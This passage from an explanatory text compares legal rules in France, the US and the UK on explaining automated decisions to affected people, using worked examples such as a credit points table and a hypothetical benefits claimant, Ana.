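France also limits which algorithms an authority may use as the sole basis for a decision. In 2018 its Constitutional Council ruled that the authority must have enough command of the algorithm to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. The authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Officials could still use a learned model that they had trained, checked and then left unchanged, but only if they could explain its decisions in that much detail, which may be impossible for a large neural network.

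The council treated secrecy similarly. If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without violating a protected secret, it can't use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. The judge in the Houston teachers' case reached much the same solution. But the rules leave gaps. Protected secrets include some information about detecting offences, so a family that a program picked for a fraud check might learn much less than Ana.

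### The United States: the main reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

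For points-based scores, the commentary describes ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. In the invented points table from earlier, the lender accepts anyone with up to 1 point and refuses an applicant who has 2. The comparison might look like this:

| Fact | Her points | Average among people with 1 point | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
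| Less than a year in the job | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| High debts | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Customer for more than five years | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The missed payment hurt her most, followed by her new job, so the lender would give those two reasons. When a lender relies on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

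The lender has to give the real reasons, even if they sound odd. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so listing "length of employment" is enough.

These credit rules help people find errors in their records but do little to help them find errors in the rules a program applies. A notice in this style would give Ana "household income" as the reason, which is accurate but useless to her. Rules for American public benefits can require more. Under Medicaid, for example, the agency must state its specific reasons and cite the regulations that support them. Even then, a program with no code for Article 2 would cite only the articles it had applied.

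### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. In most cases, organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

In return, an organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It must inform them even if they don't ask, which would help Ana because she has no reason to suspect a mistake. But "information about decisions" could mean anything from a full calculation to a notice that a program had decided. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but they aren't bound by it.

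### Who must tell whom what

| Rule | Who must tell whom | What they must tell | Would it reveal Ana's error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by computer, to the person who asks | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Yes, if it says whose incomes the program added |
| GDPR, right to a copy of one's data | Any organisation that holds the data, to the person who asks | The data, including results it has calculated | Partly: she would see the 1,850 euros but not the rule |
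| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A lender, to the consumer who asks | The logic, risks and effect of the automated assessment | Not applicable to benefits |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, to the affected person who asks | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Not applicable to her rule program |
| French rules on algorithms | A public authority, to the person concerned | In the decision, that it used an algorithm; on request, the data, parameters and operations in their case | Yes, once she asked and compared the sum with Article 2 |
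| US credit rules | A lender, to the refused applicant | The specific main reasons | Not applicable to benefits, and "household income" wouldn't reveal it |
| UK Act of 2025 | An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, to the person concerned | Information about the decision, and a way to contest it | Only if the information included the calculation |
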